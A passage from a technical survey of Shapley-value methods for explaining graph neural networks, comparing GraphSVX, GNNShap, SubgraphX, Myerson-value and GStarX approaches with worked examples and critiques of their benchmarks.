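2. Change the graph to match. An absent feature of the target takes its average over the dataset, and an absent node loses all its edges.
3. If a present node no longer has a path to the target, restore a shortest path between them.
4. Run the GNN on the changed graph and record the score of the predicted class.
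5. After many coalitions, fit a weighted linear regression that predicts the output from who was present. Its coefficients are the attributions.

The only features GraphSVX treats as players are the target node's own. If the nodes are papers, the words in a neighbouring paper count towards that neighbour's score, so the same information isn't counted twice. In graph classification, which has no target node, GraphSVX scores either the nodes or the features, but not both.

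The path repair in step 3 helps when relevant nodes are far from the target. It raised accuracy by an average of 19% on two artificial datasets of this kind, and made no difference on two others where most relevant nodes were direct neighbours.

The paper is inconsistent about the features of the nodes along a restored path. The main text gives them average values, but the pseudocode in the appendix gives them the target's values. In the path t–a–b from the section on masking, the features were 0, 1 and 1, and the output for t was $x_a+2x_b$. When b is present and a is absent, the output is 2.67 if a gets the average feature of 2/3, and 2 if it gets t's feature of 0. The Shapley values of a and b are then 0.67 and 2.33 under the first rule, and 1 and 2 under the second. The value of b is higher under the first rule because b gets credit for a's average feature. The pseudocode also chooses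 at random among equally short paths, so the same coalition can produce different outputs.

### The kernel and the theorem

With $M$ players, a coalition $z$ that contains $|z|$ of them gets the weight

$$\pi_z=\frac{M-1}{M\,|z|\,\binom{M-1}{|z|}}.$$

This is KernelSHAP's weight in another form, because

$$M\binom{M-1}{|z|}=(M-|z|)\binom{M}{|z|}.$$

Duval and Malliaros set $M=F+N$ for $F$ features and $N$ nodes, but elsewhere they exclude the target node from the players. If $N$ includes the target, $M$ should be $F+N-1$, because the regression gives Shapley values only when $M$ is the number of players.

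Their main theorem states that the regression computes "the extension of the Shapley values to graphs", assuming that the features are independent and the model is linear. The theorem's value function is the model's expected output given the target's present features. The two assumptions justify using average features to compute it. If the features are independent, the absent ones can vary without regard to the present ones. If the model is also linear, it can process their average once instead of processing many possible values and averaging the outputs.

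GNNs are generally not linear. Suppose a feature is 0 or 2 with equal probability, and the model outputs $\max(0,x-1)$. The expected output is 1/2, but the output at the feature's average value, 1, is 0. Without the two assumptions, the regression still yields exact Shapley values if it uses every coalition, but for a different game, in which absent features are set to their averages and absent nodes are isolated.

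### The shortcut for features and nodes

GraphSVX reduces the number of players before sampling by leaving out nodes beyond the receptive field and features whose values are close to the dataset average. To check what this loses, Duval and Malliaros included them again. The features then received 5% of the difference between the prediction and the average prediction, and the nodes 8%. Nodes that cannot affect the output should get zero, so the 8% probably reflects sampling error. In a GCN, part of it could also be a real effect, because cutting the edges of a node just outside the receptive field changes the degrees of nodes inside it.

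A second way of reducing the number of coalitions changes the attributions themselves. GraphSVX samples coalitions of features with no nodes present, and coalitions of nodes with all features present. With 10 features and 10 nodes, this leaves about 2,000 possible coalitions instead of about a million. But it never tests a node when any features are absent, or a feature when any nodes are present.

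Suppose an account triggers an alert only if it has high turnover and a link to a known launderer. The output is the product of one feature and one node, so it is 1 if both are present and 0 otherwise.

| Present | Output | Does GraphSVX's shortcut use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | Yes |
| High turnover | 0 | Yes |
| Launderer | 0 | No |
| Both | 1 | Yes |

Turnover and the launderer each have a joint Shapley value of 1/2. Under the shortcut, turnover gets 0 because it adds nothing when no nodes are present, and the launderer gets 1 because it completes the pair. Sampling nodes before features would swap these two values. In general, the shortcut averages only over orders in which every feature arrives before every node.

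Duval and Malliaros defend the shortcut with an axiom they call relative efficiency. It requires the feature scores to add up to the prediction for the isolated target minus the average prediction, and the node scores to add up to what the rest of the graph contributes. They consider this split more intuitive and report that it produced identical explanations from fewer samples.

The split is a reasonable way to measure how much the graph adds to what the model would predict from the target alone. But it conflicts with symmetry, which Duval and Malliaros also adopt for features and nodes together. In the alert example, turnover and the launderer contribute equally to every coalition, so symmetry requires equal scores, while relative efficiency requires 0 for turnover and 1 for the launderer. Scores from the shortcut should therefore not be presented as joint Shapley values, because an investigator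 who read them that way would wrongly conclude that the account's turnover played no part in the alert.

### What GraphSVX's tests measure

Duval and Malliaros first tested whether GraphSVX recovers planted patterns. For node classification, they used four artificial graphs in which a node's label depends on its role in a small motif, such as a house, a cycle or a grid. For graph classification, they used BA-2Motifs and 4,337 MUTAG molecules. For a five-node motif, accuracy measures how well the explainer's top five nodes match the motif. GraphSVX did better than GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and PGM-Explainer on all tasks but one. Duval and Malliaros expected PGExplainer to do better on MUTAG because the answer key, which consists of NO₂ and NH₂ groups, suits methods that score edges.

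These results assume that the GNN relies on the motif, and an experiment in the appendix gives another reason for caution. It compares ways of choosing coalitions, with these accuracies:

| Coalitions | BA-Shapes | BA-Community | Tree-Cycles | Tree-Grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all, features and nodes jointly | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Random sample | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Mostly very small and very large ones | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
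| The same, with the shortcut | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| The shortcut with a better allocation of samples | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

The first row should be closest to the exact joint Shapley values, but the last row has the highest accuracy on every dataset. More samples don't always raise accuracy either. On Tree-Cycles, it rose from 0.83 with 500 samples to 0.95 with 1,500, then fell to 0.88 with 3,000. Perhaps the GNN also uses nodes outside the motif, or perhaps exact Shapley values spread credit too widely to single out the motif. In either case, GraphSVX's high accuracy isn't evidence that it estimates Shapley values well.

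The test also provides little evidence of how the shortcut affects features. All nodes in BA-Shapes have the same features, so replacing a feature with its average changes nothing. BA-Community has informative features, and the main text reports that GraphSVX identified them with 100% accuracy. According to the appendix, this figure comes from a variant that masks a feature across the whole neighbourhood and does not treat nodes as players. The standard version reached 65%.

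The second group of tests used Cora and PubMed, which have no ground-truth explanations. Duval and Malliaros added 20% more features, all noise (287 for Cora and 100 for PubMed), and retrained a GCN and a GAT. They explained the predictions for 50 test nodes and counted the noise features among the highest-ranked ones. The baselines included the tabular forms of LIME and SHAP, as well as GraphLIME and GNNExplainer. GraphSVX selected almost no noise features, and generally fewer than the baselines.

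As with the similar test of GraphLIME, this result supports GraphSVX only if the networks ignored the noise. Duval and Malliaros checked this assumption in a related experiment with noisy nodes, using the GAT's attention weights. The GAT gave noisy nodes an average weight of 0.11, compared with 0.15 for ordinary nodes. If these weights reflect influence on the prediction, noisy nodes had almost three-quarters as much influence as ordinary ones, so a faithful explanation might have to include some of them.

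### Why use edges as players?

A node's score combines every effect that depends on the node's presence. If A and B are friends of the target and of each other, A's messages can reach the target directly or through B, and only edge scores separate these two routes. In molecules, edges are chemical bonds, and chemists often want to assess them individually.

Edge scores also have a drawback, because an edge next to the target shares the credit for everything that passes through it. Suppose 50 nodes can reach the target only through node a, and each of their messages raises the output by 1. Every message needs the edge between a and the target, so that edge gets half the credit for each one, or 25 in total, even if a's own features contribute nothing. Each of the 50 edges behind it gets 1/2. The target's own features aren't players, so their separate effect becomes part of the base value.

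Mastropietro and Bajorath (2022) describe EdgeSHAPer, which estimates the Shapley values of edges by Monte Carlo sampling. For each edge, it samples coalitions of the other edges, runs the GNN on each coalition with and without the edge, and averages the differences in output. A positive value means that the edge supports the prediction, and a negative value means that the edge counts against it.

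The average becomes more accurate slowly as samples are added. If an edge adds 1 to half of the sampled coalitions and nothing to the rest, its Shapley value is 0.5, and 100 independent samples give a standard error of 0.05. Reducing this to 0.005 takes 10,000 samples. Each sample requires two runs of the GNN and helps estimate the value of only one edge. At 100 samples per edge, explaining a prediction takes 6,000 runs for a molecule with 30 bonds and 200,000 for a node with 1,000 edges in its receptive field.

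This amount of computation is manageable for molecules, and chemists use the method. *Odor-Sight*, a web platform that predicts odorant activity, scores bonds with EdgeSHAPer. *Explainable artificial intelligence reveals divergent learning* applies EdgeSHAPer to reduced graphs, which are simplified representations of molecules that can't be used with some other explainers, such as PGExplainer. *Homogeneous catalyst graph neural network* samples Shapley values for atoms instead of bonds to find which atoms make a catalyst more selective.

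*Cross-Species Multitask Learning with Molecular and ADME Descriptors* explains a model of drug metabolism in two separate analyses. KernelSHAP scores the molecule's numerical descriptors while the graph input stays at a fixed background value, and EdgeSHAPer scores the bonds. The descriptor analysis has a weakness similar to that of GraphSVX's shortcut. If a descriptor matters only in combination with a particular structure, its score depends on whether the background contains that structure.

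### How GNNShap samples coalitions

Akkas and Azad, who introduced *GNNShap*, return to KernelSHAP's regression, in which every run of the GNN helps to estimate the values of all edges. They first discard edges whose messages cannot reach the target within the GNN's layers. In a two-layer GNN, for example, a message between two nodes that are both two links away from the target would need a third layer to reach it. This reduced the average number of players from 124 to 46 on Cora, and from 7,374 to 948 on a network of Facebook pages.

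The main change concerns which coalitions to sample. KernelSHAP's formula gives a mid-sized coalition little weight, but there are so many of them that their combined weight is considerable. For $n$ edges, all coalitions of size $s$ together have the weight

$$\rho_s=\frac{n-1}{s(n-s)}.$$

GNNShap distributes its samples across coalition sizes in proportion to $\rho_s$. With 30 edges, $\rho_1=1$ and $\rho_{15}\approx0.13$, so about 420 of 25,000 samples initially go to coalitions of 15 edges. Only 30 coalitions have one edge, far fewer than the samples allotted to them, so GNNShap moves the surplus to other sizes. GraphSVX starts with the smallest and largest coalitions and works inwards, setting aside a tenth of its samples for random coalitions.

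A sampler that skips medium-sized coalitions can miss which links matter. Suppose an account has 30 links, ten of them to suspicious accounts, and the GNN flags the account if at least five of those ten are present. The suspicious links have Shapley values of 1/10 each, and the others have 0. If a sampler tried only coalitions with at most three links present or at most three absent, the output would always be 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. Since the output wouldn't depend on which kind of link was present, the regression would give all 30 links a value of 1/30.

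GNNShap saves time mainly by batching. It places many copies of the target's neighbourhood in one large graph, with no edges between the copies, and deletes different edges in each. A single pass on a graphics processor (GPU) returns the outputs for all these coalitions. For 10,000 samples per node, this made predictions between 12 and 104 times faster, depending on the dataset. On Cora, the time for 100 explanations fell from 519 seconds to 7. GNNShap also skips coalitions in which the target has no incoming edge, since their output is already known. These made up 23–29% of the samples.

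### Fidelity and speed

Akkas and Azad compared GNNShap with other explainers on two-layer GCNs and six datasets, using the first 100 test nodes of each. For Fid+ they removed the ten highest-ranked edges, and for Fid− the 30% ranked lowest. Both scores use the absolute change in probability, so a change in either direction counts. The table gives the results for Cora and PubMed, with the time in seconds for all 100 nodes:

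| Explainer | Cora Fid+ | Cora Fid− | Cora time | PubMed Fid+ | PubMed Fid− | PubMed time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNShap, 10,000 samples | 0.206 | 0.009 | 7 | 0.136 | 0.011 | 5 |
| GraphSVX's sampling within GNNShap | 0.200 | 0.062 | 24 | 0.131 | 0.093 | 26 |
| GraphSVX, 1,000 samples | 0.178 | 0.074 | 908 | 0.138 | 0.047 | 1,282 |
| PGM-Explainer | 0.133 | 0.025 | 734 | 0.073 | 0.029 | 4,793 |
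| Gradients (Saliency) | 0.108 | 0.021 | 0.4 | 0.086 | 0.030 | 0.4 |
| PGExplainer, after training | 0.081 | 0.062 | 0.4 | 0.056 | 0.065 | 1.6 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.032 | 0.030 | 96 | 0.038 | 0.049 | 96 |

GNNShap had the lowest Fid− on all six datasets and the highest or joint-highest Fid+ on all but PubMed. It was 72 to 245 times as fast as GraphSVX while using ten times as many samples.

The direct comparison with GraphSVX is also uneven because GraphSVX scores nodes, not edges. Akkas and Azad gave each edge the average score of the two nodes it connects, so an edge between two important nodes ranks highly even if little information passes along it. The second row of the table is a fairer comparison because it keeps GNNShap's edges and 10,000 samples and changes only how coalitions are chosen. The gap in Fid+ almost disappears, but the gap in Fid− remains large. Mid-sized coalitions evidently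 matter most for identifying unimportant edges, whose small values are easily obscured by sampling error.

GNNShap and the test both delete edges. In Di Mauro and colleagues' experiments, this kind of match between explainer and test usually improved the scores of edge rankings, so it may explain some of GNNShap's lead, especially over GNNExplainer.

Fidelity also does not measure how accurate the estimated Shapley values are. Increasing the number of samples from 10,000 to 50,000 hardly changed the scores on any dataset, which suggests that the rankings had largely stabilized, but inaccurate values can still produce correct rankings. Akkas and Azad acknowledge that their sampling does not guarantee accurate values. Muschalik and colleagues avoid the problem for some GNNs by computing the values exactly.

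### Larger graphs and many targets

The number of samples has to grow with the graph. *Scalable GNN Explanations with Distributed Shapley Values* (Akkas, Devarakonda and Azad, 2026) introduces DistShap, which splits GNNShap's work among up to 128 GPUs. DistShap's explanations stopped improving at about 60,000 samples per node on a co-author network and about 600,000 on larger graphs, where the nodes chosen for explanation had 50,000 to 100,000 edges in their receptive fields. Recording which of 100,000 edges are present in each of 600,000 coalitions takes 60 billion entries, and GNNShap ran out of memory on these graphs. DistShap explained 50 nodes in 106 to 171 seconds.

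The same experiments show that sampling can fail badly when there are many players. On nodes of the co-author network with at least 1,000 edges in their receptive fields, removing GNNShap's top ten edges changed the predicted probability by 0.060, while removing GraphSVX's top ten changed it by only 0.002. For 50 nodes, GraphSVX took 11,828 seconds, GNNShap took 105 seconds, and DistShap took 16 seconds on eight GPUs. Even 600,000 samples provide only 6 to 12 coalitions per edge on the largest neighbourhoods. That may be enough to find the most influential edges, but small differences between the remaining scores are not very reliable.

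*Explainable AI for Jet Tagging* (2026) applies GNNShap to a GNN that classifies particle jets. The paper describes the sampler as choosing all coalition sizes with equal probability, which differs from GNNShap's original rule, so users should check which version they have. Heidari and Rabusseau explain how their surrogate could use edges as players by deleting those absent from a coalition. *QGShap* (2025) proposes quantum acceleration.

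In *Parallelizing Node-Level Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, Llorente, Boal and colleagues (2026) reduce the time needed to explain every node in a graph. Explaining two nodes in one pass can merge the two scores of a neighbour they share into one. To avoid this, they divide the graph into clusters, copy the neighbours that each cluster needs from outside, and explain one node per cluster at a time. With 128 clusters, GNNExplainer took 128 seconds to explain all of Cora instead of 3,069, but the copies increased the number of nodes almost 29-fold.

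Llorente and colleagues present their approach as suitable for any explainer, but their reported experiments use gradients and GNNExplainer, not Shapley values. GNNShap avoids the problem of merged scores because each coalition gets its own copy of one target's neighbourhood, though clustering could still help it process several targets together. Llorente and colleagues also offer a version that needs less computation because it restores only some of the edges between clusters. Omitting the rest would be risky for Shapley values, because an edge missing from the start isn't a player, and its absence can change the values of all the other edges.

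### Pruning edges by Shapley value

If Shapley values reflect what a GNN relies on, deleting the edges with the lowest values should barely reduce its accuracy. Akkas and Azad (2025), in *Shapley-Value-Based Graph Sparsification for GNN Inference*, tested this on a larger scale than the usual fidelity tests. They used GNNShap to explain the predicted class of every node, averaged each edge's values over all the nodes whose predictions use it, and deleted the edges with the lowest averages. They then measured test accuracy without retraining the network.

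Akkas and Azad could use GNNShap to delete 80% of the edges in Cora and lose less than 2% in accuracy, with either a GCN or a GAT. The same was true of PubMed with a GCN. With a GAT, they could delete 80% of the edges in PubMed, or 55% in a co-author network, without losing any accuracy. Pruning by GNNShap generally preserved accuracy better than pruning by other explainers. The exception was CiteSeer, another citation network, where all explainers did about equally well with a GCN. Akkas and Azad attribute this to the model's low accuracy on CiteSeer (71%). GraphSVX didn't finish explaining the two larger graphs within ten hours.

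When Akkas and Azad replaced the Shapley values with their absolute values, accuracy after pruning fell considerably, because the pruned graph kept edges that counted strongly against the predictions. Several of the other explainers produce only non-negative scores, which may be why they did worse, even if they identify influential edges correctly.

This is useful evidence of faithfulness because the network stays the same, the edges are scored without a human-provided answer key, and the values predict the effect of deleting thousands of edges at once. But part of the result follows from the procedure. An edge with a negative value lowers the probability of the class the model already predicts, so deleting it tends to preserve that prediction, whether right or wrong. Akkas and Azad warn that the explanations can mislead if the model performs poorly.

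Accuracy is also an indirect measure of faithfulness, because it compares predictions with the true labels rather than with the model's original predictions. If pruning changes ten correct predictions to wrong ones and ten wrong ones to correct ones, accuracy stays the same although 20 predictions have changed. The share of predictions that stay the same would be a better measure. Averaging can also hide an edge's importance, since an edge that is vital to one node but irrelevant to many others may get a low average. The baselines don't include random deletion, which would show how much of the accuracy depends on choosing the right edges and how much the networks can achieve with few edges of any kind.

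## Shapley values for subgraphs and connected coalitions

GraphSVX and GNNShap score individual nodes or edges and allow any set of them to be a coalition, connected or not. Other methods use the graph's structure to define the game. SubgraphX treats a connected subgraph as one player. L-Shapley, C-Shapley, the Myerson value and GStarX keep single nodes as players but limit which coalitions count.

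### How SubgraphX searches

*On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* introduces SubgraphX, a method for finding the connected subgraph, up to a chosen size, that contributes most to a prediction. Even a small graph can have too many connected subgraphs to score them all, so SubgraphX uses Monte Carlo tree search.

The root of the search tree is the whole graph. Each step down removes one node and its edges, and if the graph falls apart, only the largest piece survives. A branch ends when the subgraph is small enough. At each step, the search chooses the removal $a$ with the highest value of

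$$\frac{W_a}{C_a}+\lambda R_a\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b C_b}}{1+C_a}.$$

$C_a$ is the number of times the search has chosen $a$, $W_a$ is the total score of the final subgraphs it reached that way, and $R_a$ is the score of the subgraph that remains after $a$. The first term favours removals that have led to good results, and the second favours those the search has rarely tried. Suppose $\lambda=10$, and the search has chosen a removal with $R=0.3$ four times, with an average final score of 0.3. Its value is 0.3 + 10 × 0.3 × 2/5 = 1.5. An untried removal with $R=0.2$ has a value of 10 × 0.2 × 2 = 4, so the search tries that next. After 20 rounds, SubgraphX returns the final subgraph with the highest score.

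To save time, the search considers only 12 removals at each step, either the nodes with the fewest links or those with the most. On 50 molecules, removing the nodes with the most links first took 22 seconds, compared with 107 for those with the fewest, but fidelity fell from 0.66 to 0.61.

### The subgraph as a single player

A subgraph's score is its Shapley value in a game where the subgraph is one player and each remaining node is another, so each candidate subgraph has its own game. This score generally differs from the sum of the nodes' own Shapley values. For example, if the output is 1 when three particular nodes are all present and 0 otherwise, each of those nodes gets 1/3. Merging two of them into one player leaves two players that must both be present, so the merged pair gets 1/2 instead of 2/3.

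For a GNN with $L$ layers, SubgraphX includes only players within $L$ links of the subgraph. It draws 100 coalitions $S_t$ of these players, sets the features of all absent nodes to zero, and averages the subgraph's contributions:

$$\text{Score}(g)=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[f(S_t\cup g)-f(S_t)\big].$$

The limit of $L$ links is an approximation. Two nodes that are $2L$ links apart can both send messages to a node halfway between them, and in graph classification the readout can combine nodes at any distance.

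The formula gives every sampled coalition the same weight, whereas the Shapley value gives coalitions different weights depending on their size. The two agree only if the sampler draws each coalition with a probability equal to its Shapley weight. One way to do this is to put all players in random order and take those that come before the subgraph. Another is to draw the coalition's size uniformly and then pick a random coalition of that size, as Tarkowski, Matejczyk and colleagues (2020), in *Monte Carlo Techniques for Approximating the Myerson Value*, and *RelShap* (2026) both do. With $n$ players, a particular coalition of size $s$ then has probability

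$$\frac1n\cdot\frac{1}{\binom{n-1}{s}}=\frac{s!\,(n-s-1)!}{n!},$$

which is exactly the Shapley weight.

Including each player by a coin flip would generally not give the Shapley value. Suppose there are ten other players, and the subgraph adds 1 only when all ten are present. Its Shapley value is 1/11, or about 0.09. Coin flips would include all ten in only one of every 1,024 draws on average, so the subgraph's average contribution would be about 0.001.

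The pseudocode for SubgraphX doesn't specify how to draw coalitions. The implementation in DGL, a software library for graph learning, uses random orders, so its average matches the Shapley weights. But unlike the paper's algorithm, it includes players only up to $L-1$ links away and keeps all nodes beyond them present instead of setting their features to zero. If the output is 1 only when the subgraph and some distant node are both present, the subgraph gets 0 under the paper's rule and 1 under DGL's. Its Shapley value with all nodes as players is 1/2.

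DGL's version for graphs with several node types has more serious problems. It shuffles each type separately, which doesn't reproduce the Shapley weights. It also restores the subgraph's features in the run that should leave them out, so every contribution has the wrong sign.

### SubgraphX on BBBP

The speed test used 50 molecules from BBBP, a dataset that labels molecules by whether they can cross from the blood into the brain. The 50 molecules had 25 atoms on average.

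| Method | Seconds per molecule | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| SubgraphX | 77.8 | 0.55 |
| The same search, sampling from all nodes | 865.4 | 0.53 |
| GNNExplainer | 16.2 | 0.19 |
| PGExplainer | 0.02, after 362 of training | 0.18 |

The SubgraphX paper says SubgraphX is 11 times as fast as sampling from all nodes because it samples only from nearby ones. But the slower version drew 1,000 coalitions per score and SubgraphX drew 100, and that difference alone accounts for nearly all of the speedup. Sampling from nearby nodes may require fewer samples, but the experiment didn't test 100 samples from all nodes.

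SubgraphX's lead in fidelity is also hard to interpret, because its search objective is very close to what the test measures. The test uses Fid+ with the features of the explanation's nodes set to zero, which measures the subgraph's contribution to the coalition of all other nodes. If every node is within reach of the subgraph, that contribution is one of the terms in the Shapley value. With ten other players, it has 1/11 of the total weight.

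GNNExplainer instead aims to preserve the prediction, which is closer to seeking a good Fid−. Both it and PGExplainer score edges, which the test converted to nodes. In six experiments on five datasets, including BBBP, SubgraphX had the highest fidelity five times and was close behind PGExplainer once, but the same objection applies. Independent benchmarks, covered in a later section, are a better test.

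### L-Shapley and C-Shapley

Chen, Song and colleagues proposed two methods that restrict coalitions when the features form a graph. Their examples were texts, where each word is linked to the next, and images, where each pixel is linked to its neighbours.

L-Shapley ("local") computes a feature's exact Shapley value among the features within $k$ links of it and treats all features further away as absent. For a text of $d$ words, this takes $2^{2k}d$ runs of the model instead of $2^d$. With $k=1$, a text of 100 words needs 400 runs.

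C-Shapley ("connected") also leaves out disconnected coalitions, so in a text it considers only runs of consecutive words. To score "not" in the film review quoted earlier, it uses "not heartwarming" but skips "It not heartwarming". The number of model runs grows only with $k^2d$. C-Shapley gives a run $U$ of $|U|$ words the weight

$$\frac{2}{(|U|+2)(|U|+1)|U|}.$$

This is the probability that, in a random order, the words in $U$ all arrive before the two words that border it, with the scored word last among them. But a run at the start or end of a text has only one bordering word. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *GStarX*, point out that the formula is wrong there, and on most other graphs too. The same reasoning about random orders gives the correct weight for a connected set with $n$ bordering nodes:

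$$\frac{(|U|-1)!\;n!}{(|U|+n)!}.$$

For the end node of a three-node path, the correct weights for sets of one, two and three nodes are 1/2, 1/6 and 1/3, which add up to 1. The original formula gives 1/3, 1/12 and 1/30, which add up to 0.45.

Chen, Song and colleagues prove that L-Shapley and C-Shapley come close to the Shapley value if the scored feature is almost independent of distant features once some of the nearby ones are known, whether or not the model's output is also known. If the remaining dependence is at most $\varepsilon$, L-Shapley's expected error is at most $4\varepsilon$. C-Shapley requires a further condition of the same kind for features that don't border the connected set, and its error is then at most $6\varepsilon$. The proofs use the conditional rule for absent features, but the experiments replaced absent features with fixed reference values, so the bounds don't cover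 the experiments.

In those experiments, each method had four model runs per feature and was tested by masking the features it ranked highest. L-Shapley did best on film reviews, and both L-Shapley and C-Shapley beat LIME and KernelSHAP on news articles. On questions and answers from Yahoo, C-Shapley did best by a wide margin and L-Shapley did poorly, probably because the model relied on phrases longer than three words. C-Shapley also did best on two sets of images. None of the models was a GNN, so these results show only that connected coalitions can be a good use of a limited number of model runs.

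### The Myerson value

In 1977 Roger Myerson studied games in which players can cooperate only if they can communicate, directly or through other members of the coalition. A graph $G$ records who can communicate with whom. A disconnected coalition is worth the sum of what its connected pieces are worth separately:

$$v_G(S)=\sum_{R\in S/G}v(R),$$

where $S/G$ is the set of connected pieces of $S$. The Myerson value is the Shapley value of this restricted game. Myerson proved that it is the only rule with two properties. The values in each connected part of the graph add up to what that part is worth, and adding an edge changes the values of the two players it connects by the same amount.

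Suppose a model on the path a–b–c outputs 1 if a and c are both present and 0 otherwise. Without restrictions, a and c contribute equally and b never changes the output, so the Shapley values of a, b and c are 1/2, 0 and 1/2. In the restricted game, the coalition of a and c is disconnected, so its value is $v(a)+v(c)=0$, although the model outputs 1. Only the coalition of all three nodes has value 1, so each node gets a Myerson value of 1/3.

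C-Shapley takes its weights from the Myerson value, and Chen, Song and colleagues show that the two agree on a path if the effects of disconnected sets add up, which they don't in this example. Even with the corrected weights, C-Shapley gives 1/3, 0 and 1/3, because it compares the model's output for the full path with its real output for a and c. L-Shapley with $k=1$ gives all three nodes 0, since a and c never appear together in the neighbourhood of either. The error bounds don't help, because a and c become dependent once the output is known. For example, if the output is 0 and a is present, c must be absent.

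### Does b deserve its third?

One justification for b's share is that b connects a and c. Suppose a GNN classifies node c, and a's message can only arrive through b. If absent nodes are removed from the graph, a and c produce 0 without b, and the ordinary Shapley value also gives each node 1/3. If only b's features are masked, b still relays the message, so the Shapley value gives it nothing. The Myerson value then gives b credit for a connection that the masking did not remove.

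The other answer is that b gets credit without contributing anything. Suppose a GNN classifies whole molecules, and its readout responds to the presence of two particular atoms, a and c, wherever they are. Deleting b, the atom between them, wouldn't change the output. The Myerson value misrepresents what this model computes by still giving b 1/3, because it replaces the model's output for a and c without b with 0.

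Deleting b and running the GNN on a and c shows which answer applies. If the output falls to 0, b matters as a connection. If it stays at 1, b's share comes entirely from the rule for disconnected coalitions.

The rule can also assign negative credit to a node. Suppose the model outputs 1 if either a or c is present. The restricted game values the disconnected pair at 1 + 1 = 2, which is impossible if the output is a probability. Adding b connects the pair and lowers the value to 1. The Myerson values of a, b and c are therefore 2/3, −1/3 and 2/3, so b seems to count against a prediction that it doesn't affect.

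### The cost and use of Myerson values

Computing Myerson values requires the model's output only on connected subgraphs. How much this saves depends on the graph. A path of 20 nodes has 210 connected subgraphs, compared with about a million coalitions. A star of 20 nodes has 524,307, because every set that includes the centre is connected.

Restricting the game to connected coalitions can make sampling harder. Tarkowski and colleagues consider a five-node star in which a coalition of $s$ nodes is worth $s^2$. Without restrictions, a player adds at most 25 − 16 = 9. In the restricted game, the centre adds 25 − 4 = 21 when it connects four isolated leaves, each worth 1. The range of possible contributions therefore grows from 8 to 20. The number of samples that guarantees a given accuracy grows with the square of the range, so it is about six times as large. Tarkowski and colleagues reduce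 sampling error by computing the smallest and largest coalitions exactly and sampling only the rest.

Chemists have started to use the method. *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks with Myerson Values for Cheminformatics Approaches* (Homberg, Modlich et al., 2025) applies it to molecular models. The documentation of Chemprop, a package for predicting molecular properties, shows how to compute Myerson values exactly or estimate them by sampling. An atom may have a high Myerson value only because it sits between two others.

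Bui, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) make the most direct comparison with Shapley values in *Explaining Graph Neural Networks via Structure-aware Interaction Index*. Their explainer, MAGE, scores pairs of nodes with an extension of the Myerson value and then searches for important subgraphs. When they replaced this score with the corresponding extension of the Shapley value, the F1 score for finding the planted pattern fell from 0.858 to 0.709 on BA-2Motifs, and from 0.832 to 0.636 on a dataset of houses and grids. Dropping the requirement that explanations be connected made almost no difference, so the gain came from the scores.

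This suggests that leaving out disconnected coalitions helps locate a connected pattern, but like other tests with planted patterns, it's weaker evidence of faithfulness. Bui and colleagues also acknowledge that the Myerson value doesn't fully match how GNNs work. It lets all nodes in a connected piece cooperate, however far apart they are, while messages in a GNN travel only as many links as the network has layers.

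### GStarX and the Hamiache–Navarro value

Zhang and colleagues object that the Shapley value weights coalitions by size alone and ignores how their members are connected. Their example is a film review that contains the word "good" and the phrase "not a bad way to spend an hour". In the graph of this sentence, "not" connects to "good" only through "bad". The Shapley value of "good" still includes its contribution to coalitions that contain "not" but lack "bad", where the model may interpret the words as "not good". They think such coalitions unfairly reduce the word's score. They also find it insufficient to limit players to nearby nodes, since a deep GNN's receptive field may cover the whole graph, and coalitions within the receptive field still get the usual weights.

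The objection is only partly right, because the value function depends on the graph even though the weights don't. The GNN processes whatever edges remain in each coalition, so if a and c cannot interact without b, the model's output already reflects that. If the model responds to "not" and "good" without a link between them, leaving out that coalition hides part of the model's behaviour. The stronger argument for leaving out disconnected coalitions is that they may be out-of-distribution inputs.

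GStarX replaces the Shapley value with one that Gérard Hamiache and Florian Navarro proposed in 2020, the HN value. It starts from the surplus that a coalition $S$ creates with a neighbouring node $j$:

$$p(j,S)=v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)-v(\{j\}).$$

Each connected coalition then receives a small share $\tau$ of its surpluses with all its neighbours:

$$v^*(S)=v(S)+\tau\sum_{j}p(j,S).$$

A disconnected coalition receives the sum of the new values of its pieces. Repeating this step many times leads to a stable game, and a node's HN value is its value alone in that game. Zhang and colleagues compare the process to message passing, because value spreads from neighbour to neighbour.

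In the a–b–c example with $\tau=0.01$, all single nodes start at 0. In the first round, the pairs a–b and b–c each gain 0.01, because adding the missing node would raise the output to 1. In the second round, a and c each gain 0.0001 from their one valuable pair, while b gains 0.0002 because it belongs to both. This ratio persists, and the values settle at 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so b gets the most credit even though the model ignores it.

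Zhang and colleagues prefer the HN value to the Myerson value because they find Myerson's fairness rule unrealistic. They argue that if a well-connected node loses its link to a leaf, the leaf should lose more, since the other node still has its remaining links. The HN value doesn't follow Myerson's rule, but the leaf doesn't always lose more under it. In the example, cutting b–c lowers b's value by 1/2 and the leaf c's by only 1/4.

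#### The algorithm and its results

GStarX computes the HN value exactly for graphs of up to ten nodes. For larger graphs, it samples as many subgraphs as the graph has nodes, each with fewer than ten nodes. It computes HN values within each subgraph and averages each node's values across subgraphs. It then selects the highest-scoring nodes, which don't have to be connected.

This sampling changes what the scores mean. Molecules in BBBP have 24 atoms on average, so for most of them GStarX never runs the GNN on the full molecule. An effect that requires two atoms 12 links apart cannot appear in any sample, and the scores generally don't add up to the prediction.

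Zhang and colleagues evaluated GStarX with a score that they call H-Fidelity. It multiplies Fid+ by the sparsity and Fid− by the share of nodes in the explanation, rescales both, and takes their harmonic mean. An explanation with Fid+ and Fid− of 0 scores 0.5. One with a perfect Fid+ of 1 and Fid− of 0 scores 0.64 at a sparsity of 0.8, so small differences matter. The table shows each method's best result over eight levels of sparsity, for GCNs:

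| Dataset | GraphSVX | SubgraphX | GStarX |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2Motifs | 0.502 | 0.605 | 0.582 |
| BACE (molecules) | 0.507 | 0.552 | 0.593 |
| BBBP (molecules) | 0.535 | 0.561 | 0.523 |
| GraphSST2 (sentences) | 0.505 | 0.549 | 0.552 |
| MUTAG (molecules) | 0.521 | 0.525 | 0.617 |
| Twitter (sentences) | 0.499 | 0.549 | 0.572 |
| Average | 0.511 | 0.557 | 0.573 |

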